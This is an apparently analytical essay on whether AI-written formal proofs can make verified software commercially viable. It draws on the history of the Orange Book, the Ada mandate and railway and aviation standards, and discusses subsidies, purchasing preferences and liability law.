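Tensordyne, one of the two named users, designs chips. Harmonic says that Aristotle found bugs in Tensordyne's hardest circuit that appear only after 110,000 clock cycles. A Tensordyne engineer says the tool is easy to start using and covers more than traditional formal verification tools can. He doesn't say whether Tensordyne compared Aristotle with simulation alone or with an unverified AI reviewer, or how much it paid.

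The other named user is DIII-D, an American fusion research facility. Aristotle took four hours to rebuild one of its control algorithms from a research paper and a 254-word prompt. It also checked the safety of the C code and produced an equivalent chip design. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* traces this to a conference-style abstract from General Atomics, which runs the facility, and calls it an exercise. The demonstration is impressive, but neither it nor Nvidia's reported testing is a sale yet.

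Axiom's most recent achievement is in mathematics. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into 16 million lines of checked Lean. Axiom hopes AI agents will rely on such foundations when they write software. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Indian Express that this approach has limits because people can't always specify what correct code means. This problem doesn't arise with a mathematics library, so success there is weak evidence that Axiom can sell to software companies.

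The newer companies have even less of a record. &Truth was founded in early 2026, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises \$70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*. Metz describes what &Truth, Axiom and a San Francisco rival, Logical Intelligence, hope to build but names no customers for any of them. Midas plans to spend its money on turning research into a working product, and its first targets include biotech, defence and finance, according to BetaNews' *Midas wants AI systems to prove that confident-sounding responses are actually right*. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that Sequent, a London company with a tool called Alan, announced its funding only in late November.

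Pramaana Labs offers the closest thing to a direct test of whether a narrow verified tool can beat an unverified one, because tax advisers can already ask an ordinary chatbot the same questions. In its funding announcement, Pramaana Labs (2026) claims to apply formal verification commercially "at scale" and says that its system has never given a wrong answer that it had marked as verified. The company names advisers, including a former head of the American tax authority, but no customers. It also doesn't say how many answers the system has marked as verified. After 300 such answers without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level), and after 30 it could be almost 10%. According to Business Standard, the new money will pay for training models, hiring researchers and recruiting experts in each field, which suggests that much of the product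 is unfinished.

None of these accounts describes a buyer choosing between a verified AI tool and an unverified one for the same narrow job. Private contracts may exist, and customers of a company that sells security tools may not want to be named. But for now, the case that verified AI tools can win customers in open competition depends on evidence from older products and on reasoning about costs.

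### Whether buyers rejected proof or its price

Verified software may have been slow to catch on because buyers don't care much about proof, or because they care but have found it too expensive. Sales made when proof is expensive can't distinguish between these explanations. If proof adds \$2,000 to the price of a tool, a buyer who values it at \$10 and a buyer who values it at \$750 will both choose the unverified version. If it adds \$100, only the second buyer will choose the verified one.

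Several facts suggest that price was the obstacle. Amazon and the developers of etcd paid for partial formal checks, so they presumably saw value in formal assurance. Browser makers adopted verified encryption when it was free, although they may have chosen it partly for its speed. Chip makers, for whom failures are most expensive, bought more proof than most software companies. Experts were so scarce that many companies could not have bought a proof at any reasonable price.

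Some buyers with a lot to lose still relied on tests. Cost alone does not easily explain why trading engines lack proofs, since their arithmetic is a small, critical part of a rich business. Antithesis paid for formal verification, at a cost of millions of dollars according to Inc. Russia, and its tests reportedly found defects that the verification had missed. Other customers with a similar experience would have good reason to value proof less than its sellers do.

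The price explanation fits companies that make reusable components and bear the losses when these fail. For them, AI-written proofs should increase demand, and Falda's project at Bullish is an early example. Indifference is a better explanation where others bear the losses, as with free libraries, or where the customer can't judge what a proof covers. Cheaper proofs alone won't persuade those customers to pay, but they can make it unnecessary to persuade them. When Anthropic publishes a proof for an open-source library, everyone who uses that version benefits for free, as Firefox users did with HACL\*. More people use the library, but a start-up that hoped to sell the same proof loses a sale.

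The fall in price is also recent. Inc. Russia describes how an AI tool built by a researcher named Sun and her colleagues verified the protocol behind the Signal messaging app in half a day for less than \$500. A similar job had previously taken three specialists five months. Sun joined &Truth in August 2026, and Harmonic opened Aristotle to C and Verilog two months later. Companies often take longer than that to approve a new supplier, so the lack of reported sales in late 2026 is only weak evidence of indifference. If prices stay this low for several years and makers of critical components still don't buy, cost will no longer be a good explanation.

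## What purchasing rules, subsidies and liability have done and could do

A buyer who bears almost none of the losses that proofs prevent will not choose a verified product just because the proofs are cheap. Governments can change that choice by refusing to buy unverified products, paying for the proofs or making somebody liable for the losses. In the 1980s the United States tried purchasing rules for secure operating systems and for a programming language, but it had dropped both sets of rules by the end of the 1990s.

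### The Orange Book

In the 1970s the American armed forces wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Pentagon first paid research contractors to build such systems, then decided instead to publish criteria, evaluate commercial products against them and let computer companies compete for its business. The criteria came out in 1983 and became known as the Orange Book.

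The higher classes required "mandatory security", in which every file has a label such as "secret" and every user has a clearance. The system stops people from reading files above their clearance and stops programs from copying information into a file with a lower label. These rules are precise enough to serve as a formal specification.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
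|---|---|---|
| C1 | users control who can see their files | 1 |
| C2 | finer control, with a record of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | labels and mandatory security | 28 |
| B2 | a formal statement of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | a convincing argument that the design follows the policy | 5 |
| A1 | a formal proof that the design follows the policy | 4 |

The counts are Lipner's and include repeat evaluations of new versions, so fewer than 76 products passed.

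Even class A1 required a proof only about the design. Early drafts had a class A2, which would have required a proof about the source code too, but the final version mentioned code proofs only as a future possibility. Code proofs were too slow. One project of the period verified two to six lines per working day, and probably fewer than 200 people could do the work. At four lines a day, one specialist would have needed about 11 years to verify a kernel of 10,000 lines. Kleppmann calculates that the seL4 team later verified about two lines per person per day. The pace had therefore not improved by 2009, although the two proofs may not have been equally demanding.

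The officials behind the Orange Book expected companies to start at C2, add mandatory security to reach B1, which they called "training wheels", and then build more secure systems. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had passed at B2 or above.

### Why Digital cancelled its secure kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, began planning a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and aimed for class A1. It had a research prototype by 1984, but outside customers didn't start full tests until late 1989. Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

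Lipner, the manager responsible, concluded that too few customers would buy the kernel. The VAX model it ran on was by then slow and expensive compared with newer ones. The kernel didn't support Ethernet, which customers wanted, and it was designed for shared computers when many customers were moving to workstations. American export rules would also have made it hard to sell even to allied countries.

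In the break-even condition, the eight-year delay raised both $d$ and $g$, while the export rules reduced $n$. Digital could have fixed the technical shortcomings, but Lipner did not think sales would ever cover the cost.

He later told an audience more bluntly that "nobody wanted a system that secure", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC*. *Lessons Learned*, Lipner's talk about his failed projects, lists "reliance on government claims about the market" among the common causes of failure.

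Lipner was defending his own decision in his account, and some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential customers. But Honeywell had a similar experience with SCOMP, the first system to reach A1. The company sold fewer than 30 of them and never broke even on the system. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating instead of B3 would expand the market by 5% at most, so Honeywell aimed for B3.

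Government agencies helped keep the market for secure systems small. They would ask for strong security when they invited bids, then waive or weaken the requirement because a less secure system was cheaper and more up to date. Low sales raised the price of secure systems further. In the invented example of a \$2 million proof, each customer's share is \$2,000 with 1,000 customers but about \$67,000 with 30.

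The systems also enforced a rule that most customers didn't want. Infosecurity Magazine gives Lipner's example of a user who was logged in at top secret and received a secret email. To reply, the user had to log out and log in again at the lower level, or someone had to make an exception to the rule. An experiment at the Naval Research Laboratory found that a military email system built on this model was almost unusable. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to their records than about secrecy. Cheaper proofs would not have solved either problem, because the specification was unsuitable.

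### "C2 by '92"

By the late 1980s the government had set a lower goal. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use systems of at least class C2, under the slogan "C2 by '92". This time vendors responded, and the number of evaluations completed across all classes rose from two in 1987 to 17 in 1994. It became hard for an agency to buy a commercial operating system that had not passed at C2.

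Companies built the C2 features into their standard products, so buyers didn't have to choose between a secure system and a modern one. Lipner sees a stronger case that the Orange Book raised ordinary standards than that it created highly secure systems. But he leaves open whether companies would have added these features anyway.

The rule improved security less than one would expect from the number of certificates. In the late 1990s, vulnerability researchers showed that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than unevaluated ones. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book probably did more harm than good, partly because it diverted researchers and companies into work that customers never used.

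### The Ada mandate

The Pentagon also experimented with a programming language, Ada. It developed Ada because its software in the 1970s used an estimated 450 languages and dialects, which made programs expensive to maintain. In 1987 it began requiring Ada for new software. Ada's strict rules catch many errors before a program runs, though using it is not formal verification. SPARK, the language in which Philipp's AI agents wrote verified encryption software, is a restricted form of Ada.

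The Pentagon hoped that commercial developers would adopt Ada too. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) cites an estimate that only 2% of American applications used it. Early compilers were late, slow, unreliable and expensive. Commercial components such as databases usually came with an interface for C programs, and an Ada version could follow months or years later. Only six of the country's 53 leading computer science departments taught Ada. Programmers worried about defence cuts also had good reason to learn a language that would get them a job elsewhere.

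A mandate forces the buyer to accept these costs but doesn't remove any of them, and Pentagon managers often found ways to avoid them. Projects that wanted to use another language were supposed to apply for a waiver, but the National Research Council found that many had ignored the process.

The Council recommended keeping the Ada mandate for weapons and battlefield systems, because the Pentagon dominated that market, few commercial products existed and reliability was critical. The Pentagon also already had about 50 million lines of Ada in these systems and contractors who knew the language. But the Council found that insisting on Ada put the Pentagon at a disadvantage in payroll, logistics and other work that commercial products already did well. It admitted that it relied partly on anecdotes and expert judgment because the Pentagon's data on software projects were poor.

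The National Research Council also recommended either spending about \$15 million a year on compilers, tools and training or dropping the Ada requirement. The spending would come to about 30 cents a year for each line of existing Ada weapons software. The council compared it to paying for special materials that give a weapon an advantage but that no commercial market would supply.

The Pentagon chose to end the Ada mandate. Paige (1997), in *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, told the armed services that projects should choose a language on engineering grounds such as lifetime cost and risk. Projects still had to consider Ada but no longer needed a waiver to use another language. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reports that the office supporting Ada, with a budget of about \$4 million a year, was to close that September.

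Some suppliers welcomed the decision to end the Ada mandate. Keller quotes a marketing director at a defence electronics company as saying "It's about time". Even some of Ada's supporters disliked the mandate. Dewar (1997), in *Comments on The Decision to End the Ada Mandate*, favoured making Ada a preferred technology. He argued that an absolute mandate "generates antagonism" and makes people think the language is unsuitable wherever the mandate doesn't apply. Dewar helped found a company that sells Ada tools, so he had a commercial reason to want the language to appeal to customers outside the Pentagon.

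### Railway signals and aircraft

Railway signalling is the clearest case of a regulated market in which suppliers prove software correct. A supplier must show a safety authority that a safety-critical signalling system is safe enough before selling it. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, has long listed formal methods as "highly recommended" for the two most demanding safety levels. A supplier may use other methods but must justify the choice.

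Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998, runs without drivers. The developers of its safety software used a formal method called B. They started with a precise description of what the software had to do, added detail in stages and proved at each stage that the new version followed from the last. They then translated the result into about 86,000 lines of Ada. They reported that later testing found no errors in the proven software, and the method let them omit the usual tests of its individual parts. The Paris transport operator had its own experts in formal methods, so it was a far better informed buyer than most.

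Regulators accept the standard DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is safe, and its supplement DO-333 explains when proof can replace other evidence. Before DO-333 was published, Airbus had used proofs instead of some tests of individual functions in the A380's software. Tests on the actual flight computer are still necessary because a proof about the program may rest on wrong assumptions about the hardware.

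In both industries the unverified rival also has to pay for approval. If a proof makes tests worth $T$ unnecessary, the break-even condition becomes

$$b \cdot s \cdot \Delta p \cdot L \;>\; \frac{F - T}{n} + g + d$$

In the invented example, the proof costs \$2 million and is worth \$750 to each of 1,000 customers. If it replaces \$1.5 million of testing, its net cost falls from \$2,000 to \$500 per customer, and the verified product wins if the customer loses less than \$250 through lower performance and delay. If AI makes both the proof and the tests twenty times cheaper, the net cost falls to \$25 per customer. A proof that costs less than the tests it replaces saves money even if the buyer places no value on it.

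| Policy | Way around it | Effect on the market | Who judged compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, class A1 | agencies waived or weakened the requirement | too few sales to keep suppliers interested | government evaluators |
| "C2 by '92" | little need for one, since standard products complied | most major suppliers took part | government evaluators |
| Ada mandate | waivers, which many projects did not bother to request | strong in weapons, weak elsewhere | Pentagon managers |
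| Railway and aircraft standards | other methods, but only with equivalent evidence | all suppliers of critical systems need approval | safety authorities and independent assessors |

Waivers weakened the American rules because the officials who granted them often worked for the organisation that wanted the cheaper product. Railway and aviation authorities do not benefit from a lower price in the same way. The regulated markets are also international, so a supplier can spread the cost of a proof over sales in many countries.

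These comparisons are not controlled experiments. Software failures in trains and aircraft can kill people, so manufacturers would spend heavily on safety even without a standard. Signalling software also changes slowly and has clear requirements, as do the components that buyers have verified voluntarily. The success of proof in railways therefore does not show that the same rules would work for office software or a chatbot.

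### What public money has bought

Before the Orange Book, the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for at least four secure operating systems, sometimes jointly with other agencies. Research contractors built them, and Lipner writes that nobody had yet worked out how to turn such prototypes into commercial products. In 2014 he looked for highly secure systems of that generation and found only one still on sale, an updated version of SCOMP.

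DARPA's later programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, ran from 2012 to 2017 and had a better technical result. Its researchers put seL4 and other verified software into an unmanned helicopter. They gave a team of attackers control of one part of the mission computer, and the attackers could not reach the flight-critical systems from there. The test showed that a small verified kernel could contain a successful attack on the unverified software around it. DARPA's newer programme, PROVERS, aims to make proof tools usable by engineers who do not specialise in formal methods.

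Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it to develop the world models, specifications and proof tools that the paper describes. Like the DARPA programmes, it funds research, which can make later proofs cheaper but doesn't provide customers for verified tools.

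The Australian government funded the research centre that developed the seL4 kernel, and public money also supported much of the work on CompCert. Without that support, companies would have had to pay the full cost of developing the methods as well as applying them. Public funding has a good record of producing verified components but a poorer record of getting people to use them.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay written mainly for funders, gives another example in miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects most web traffic. Researchers spent ten years developing it, but few products use it, partly because programs written for OpenSSL, its popular unverified rival, would need rewriting to work with miTLS. A funder who pays only for the proof may end up with a correct library that goes unused.

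### Paying for proofs of shared code

Open-source libraries are the strongest case for subsidies. According to the essay, everyone who uses a library benefits from a proof, but its maintainers bear most of the cost. No single user has much reason to pay for the proof, even if it would be worth far more to users collectively than it costs.

The essay proposes two kinds of investment. Funders could try to improve AI so much that it can verify programs of more than a million lines. Or they could verify smaller libraries with existing tools, provided they have a plan to get the results adopted. To estimate the work, it assumes that proof effort grows with the square of a program's length. With seL4 as the reference, a program of $n$ lines would take

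$$\frac{20}{a} \left(\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right)^2 \text{ person-years}$$

where $a$ is the speed-up from AI. Applied to the libraries it suggests, this gives the following figures.

| Candidate | Lines of code | Person-years if AI is 10× faster | Person-years if AI is 100× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker, which isolates customers' programs in Amazon's cloud | 50,000 | 50 | 5 |
| zlib, a compression library | 55,000 | 61 | 6 |
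| libcurl, which transfers data over the internet | 149,000 | 444 | 44 |
| KVM, the hypervisor in Linux | 150,000 | 450 | 45 |
| SQLite, a database | 156,000 | 487 | 49 |

At an assumed \$250,000 per person-year, verifying zlib would cost about \$15 million with the smaller speed-up and \$1.5 million with the larger one. The essay forecast speed-ups of only 3 to 10 times over the next few years. Experiments in 2026 suggest that this was too cautious for simple properties such as the absence of crashes, which Claude proved for 239 entry points in a few weeks. Full correctness proofs for a database would be much harder. The rule that effort grows with the square of size predicts individual projects poorly, so a funder should treat these cost estimates as rough guesses.

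The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed a cheaper project in 2025 called the Great Refactor. The project would spend about \$100 million to have AI translate 100 million lines of old open-source code into Rust by 2030. That is \$1 per line, compared with the seL4 team's estimate of \$127 per line for repeating its proof. Rust's compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory, and the funders' essay attributes about 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory misuse. The translated code could still give wrong answers, and somebody would have to check that it behaves like the original. A narrow verified translator would suit this work, so the project could become the first large customer for such a tool.

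A 2024 White House report on software security urged developers to use languages such as Rust and recommended formal methods where possible. Bernardi and colleagues quote its claim that these methods can "eliminate, not just mitigate, entire bug classes". The report did not require agencies to buy verified products. Bernardi and colleagues go further and argue that software is infrastructure, like roads and water pipes. If they are right, governments have the same reason to pay for its upkeep.

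Companies that sell proofs make similar appeals. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* says that Mozilla used AI to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and warns that attackers can use the same models. Galois calls for better benchmarks, shared tools and proofs of critical systems, but it doesn't ask for a purchasing rule or say who should pay.

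### Paying for results

A government can also promise to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, which economists call an advance market commitment. The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which kills many children in poor countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged \$1.5 billion to raise the price that makers would receive for vaccines meeting set requirements. The companies had to develop the vaccines and build the factories at their own risk.

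For verified software, the promise would address the fixed cost, $F$, and the uncertainty about the number of customers, $n$. In the starting case of the invented example, the verified tool costs \$1,250 more per customer than the proof is worth to that customer. A government could promise the seller \$1,250 for each of its first 1,000 customers, or \$1.25 million in all. It would pay nothing if the proof failed or nobody wanted the tool, whereas a \$2 million research grant could be spent without producing a proof or a customer. Digital's kernel would have been a much safer investment if Digital had had such a promise instead of optimistic forecasts.

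AI makes these promises much cheaper. Suppose a customer bears only 1% of the loss from a failure, so the proof is worth \$25 to them. When the proof cost \$2,000 per customer, a government would have had to add \$1,975 for each, or almost \$2 million for 1,000 customers. Now that it costs \$100, the government needs to add only \$75 for each, or \$75,000 in all. If the certificate is sound, the proof prevents \$5 million of expected losses a year, nearly all of which would fall on other people.

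The requirements are hard to write in advance. If they are too easy, the government pays for proofs that establish little, and if they describe the wrong product, it repeats the mistake of the Orange Book. A vaccine trial measures whether people stay healthy, but a proof checker doesn't measure whether the specification is useful. The promise would work better if payment also depended on real customers adopting the product, as it does in this example.

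A purchasing preference is milder than a mandate. Agencies could subtract, say, \$1,250 from the price of a verified product when they compare bids. A manager who needs an unverified product could still buy it without a waiver, but would have to show that it was worth the difference. After 1997, by contrast, Pentagon projects had to consider Ada but gained nothing by choosing it.

| Policy | What it changes in the break-even condition | What it leaves unsolved |
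|---|---|---|
| Mandate | removes the unverified rival from the choice | $g$ and $d$, which lead buyers to seek waivers |
| Purchasing preference | adds to the buyer's benefit | purchases by private companies |
| Advance market commitment | secures revenue to cover $F$ | the seller must still finance the work |
| Public funding for proofs | pays some or all of $F$ | whether anyone adopts the result |
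| Approval that accepts proof instead of tests | reduces $F$ by $T$ | products that need no approval |
| Liability | raises the share of the loss, $s$, that buyers or sellers bear | sellers who cannot pay |

### Liability and audit laws

Liability, like a guarantee, can move losses to the seller, but the seller cannot opt out of it. In the invented example, a seller who had to compensate everyone for the whole loss would save \$5,000 per customer each year by spending \$2,000 on a proof, so verification would have been profitable even at the old price. But if one flaw hit all 1,000 customers, the seller would owe \$500 million. A small company would go bankrupt before paying that much, so it has less reason to worry about the risk unless the law also requires insurance.

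The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury, damage to private property or loss of private data because of a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive doesn't cover a company's lost business, so it would cover few of the losses from a faulty business tool. It also excludes open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, and therefore gives the maintainers of free libraries no new reason to verify them.

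A proof does not exempt a maker from the directive. It could help show that a product was not defective, but a court would still ask whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Proof may matter more to the defence, usually open to makers, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. As AI makes proofs routine, this defence could become harder to sustain for a fault that a proof would have exposed, though courts have yet to decide such a case.

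The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates how companies make and maintain products that contain software. They must not sell products with known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit, and they must fix new ones. Most of its duties apply from December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The makers of most products can assess compliance themselves, but some more sensitive products need an outside assessment. A company may use a formal proof as evidence but gets no special credit for it, so the law gives companies no reason to pay for a proof if an ordinary test report is enough to comply.

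Two California bills from 2025 also relied on outside review. An early version of SB 813 would have given AI developers a defence in some injury lawsuits if a private body had certified their systems, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Audits suit general AI products because much of what people want from these products has no formal specification. But a narrow tool with a complete proof would get the same legal benefit as a rival that had passed a well-run audit. Legislators could change this by letting a proof replace the parts of an audit it makes unnecessary, as aircraft regulators let proofs replace some tests.

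### Objections to favouring proof

Large companies might shape the rules to suit their own products. Specialists from several computer makers reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, but this didn't guarantee their products good ratings. An early draft gave IBM's security product RACF as an example of class C2, yet in 1984 evaluators placed it in C1, probably because it didn't ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this control would make the system too slow. A company that helps write a formal specification might have more influence, because a checker applies the specification as written. Publishing the specifications and providing free checkers would help smaller rivals compete, but wouldn't stop a company from proposing a rule that only its own product already meets.

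Rules can also reward paperwork. Orange Book evaluators demanded extensive design documents even for the lower classes, and companies hired people to write documents their own developers never used. One evaluator wrote in 1988 that "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". A proof checker leaves less room for opinion, but a rule that required only a successful proof would accept the AI-written Dafny programs that had no specification of their output. Officials would also need to require an independent review of the specification, and that review could become a formality too.

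A rule may also tie suppliers to old technology. The Orange Book's evaluation centre approved a few proof tools and made their developers adapt them to Multics, a mainframe system, while other users were moving to smaller machines. It then restricted who could use the tools. Railway and aircraft regulators avoid much of this problem by letting suppliers choose their methods. A rule for verified AI tools could likewise specify the property to be proved and accept any trustworthy checker. But the property can also go out of date. By the time secure operating systems were ready, customers needed protection for networks, and mandatory security was poorly suited to that. AI can now write a new proof quickly when a rule changes, but officials still have to notice that the rule needs changing.

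Finally, strict rules could drive business abroad. The Orange Book process was open only to American companies, so other countries set up their own evaluations, and many products had to go through two. Export controls kept the most secure American systems out of foreign markets. Governments can avoid putting domestic makers at a disadvantage by applying a rule to everything sold in their market, as the EU does, and by accepting proofs from other countries. A machine-checked proof should be easier to accept than a foreign inspector's report, because any country can run the checker itself. Online services are harder to regulate because customers can buy from foreign suppliers and, as Dickson pointed out, cannot tell whether the proof applies to the system they are using.
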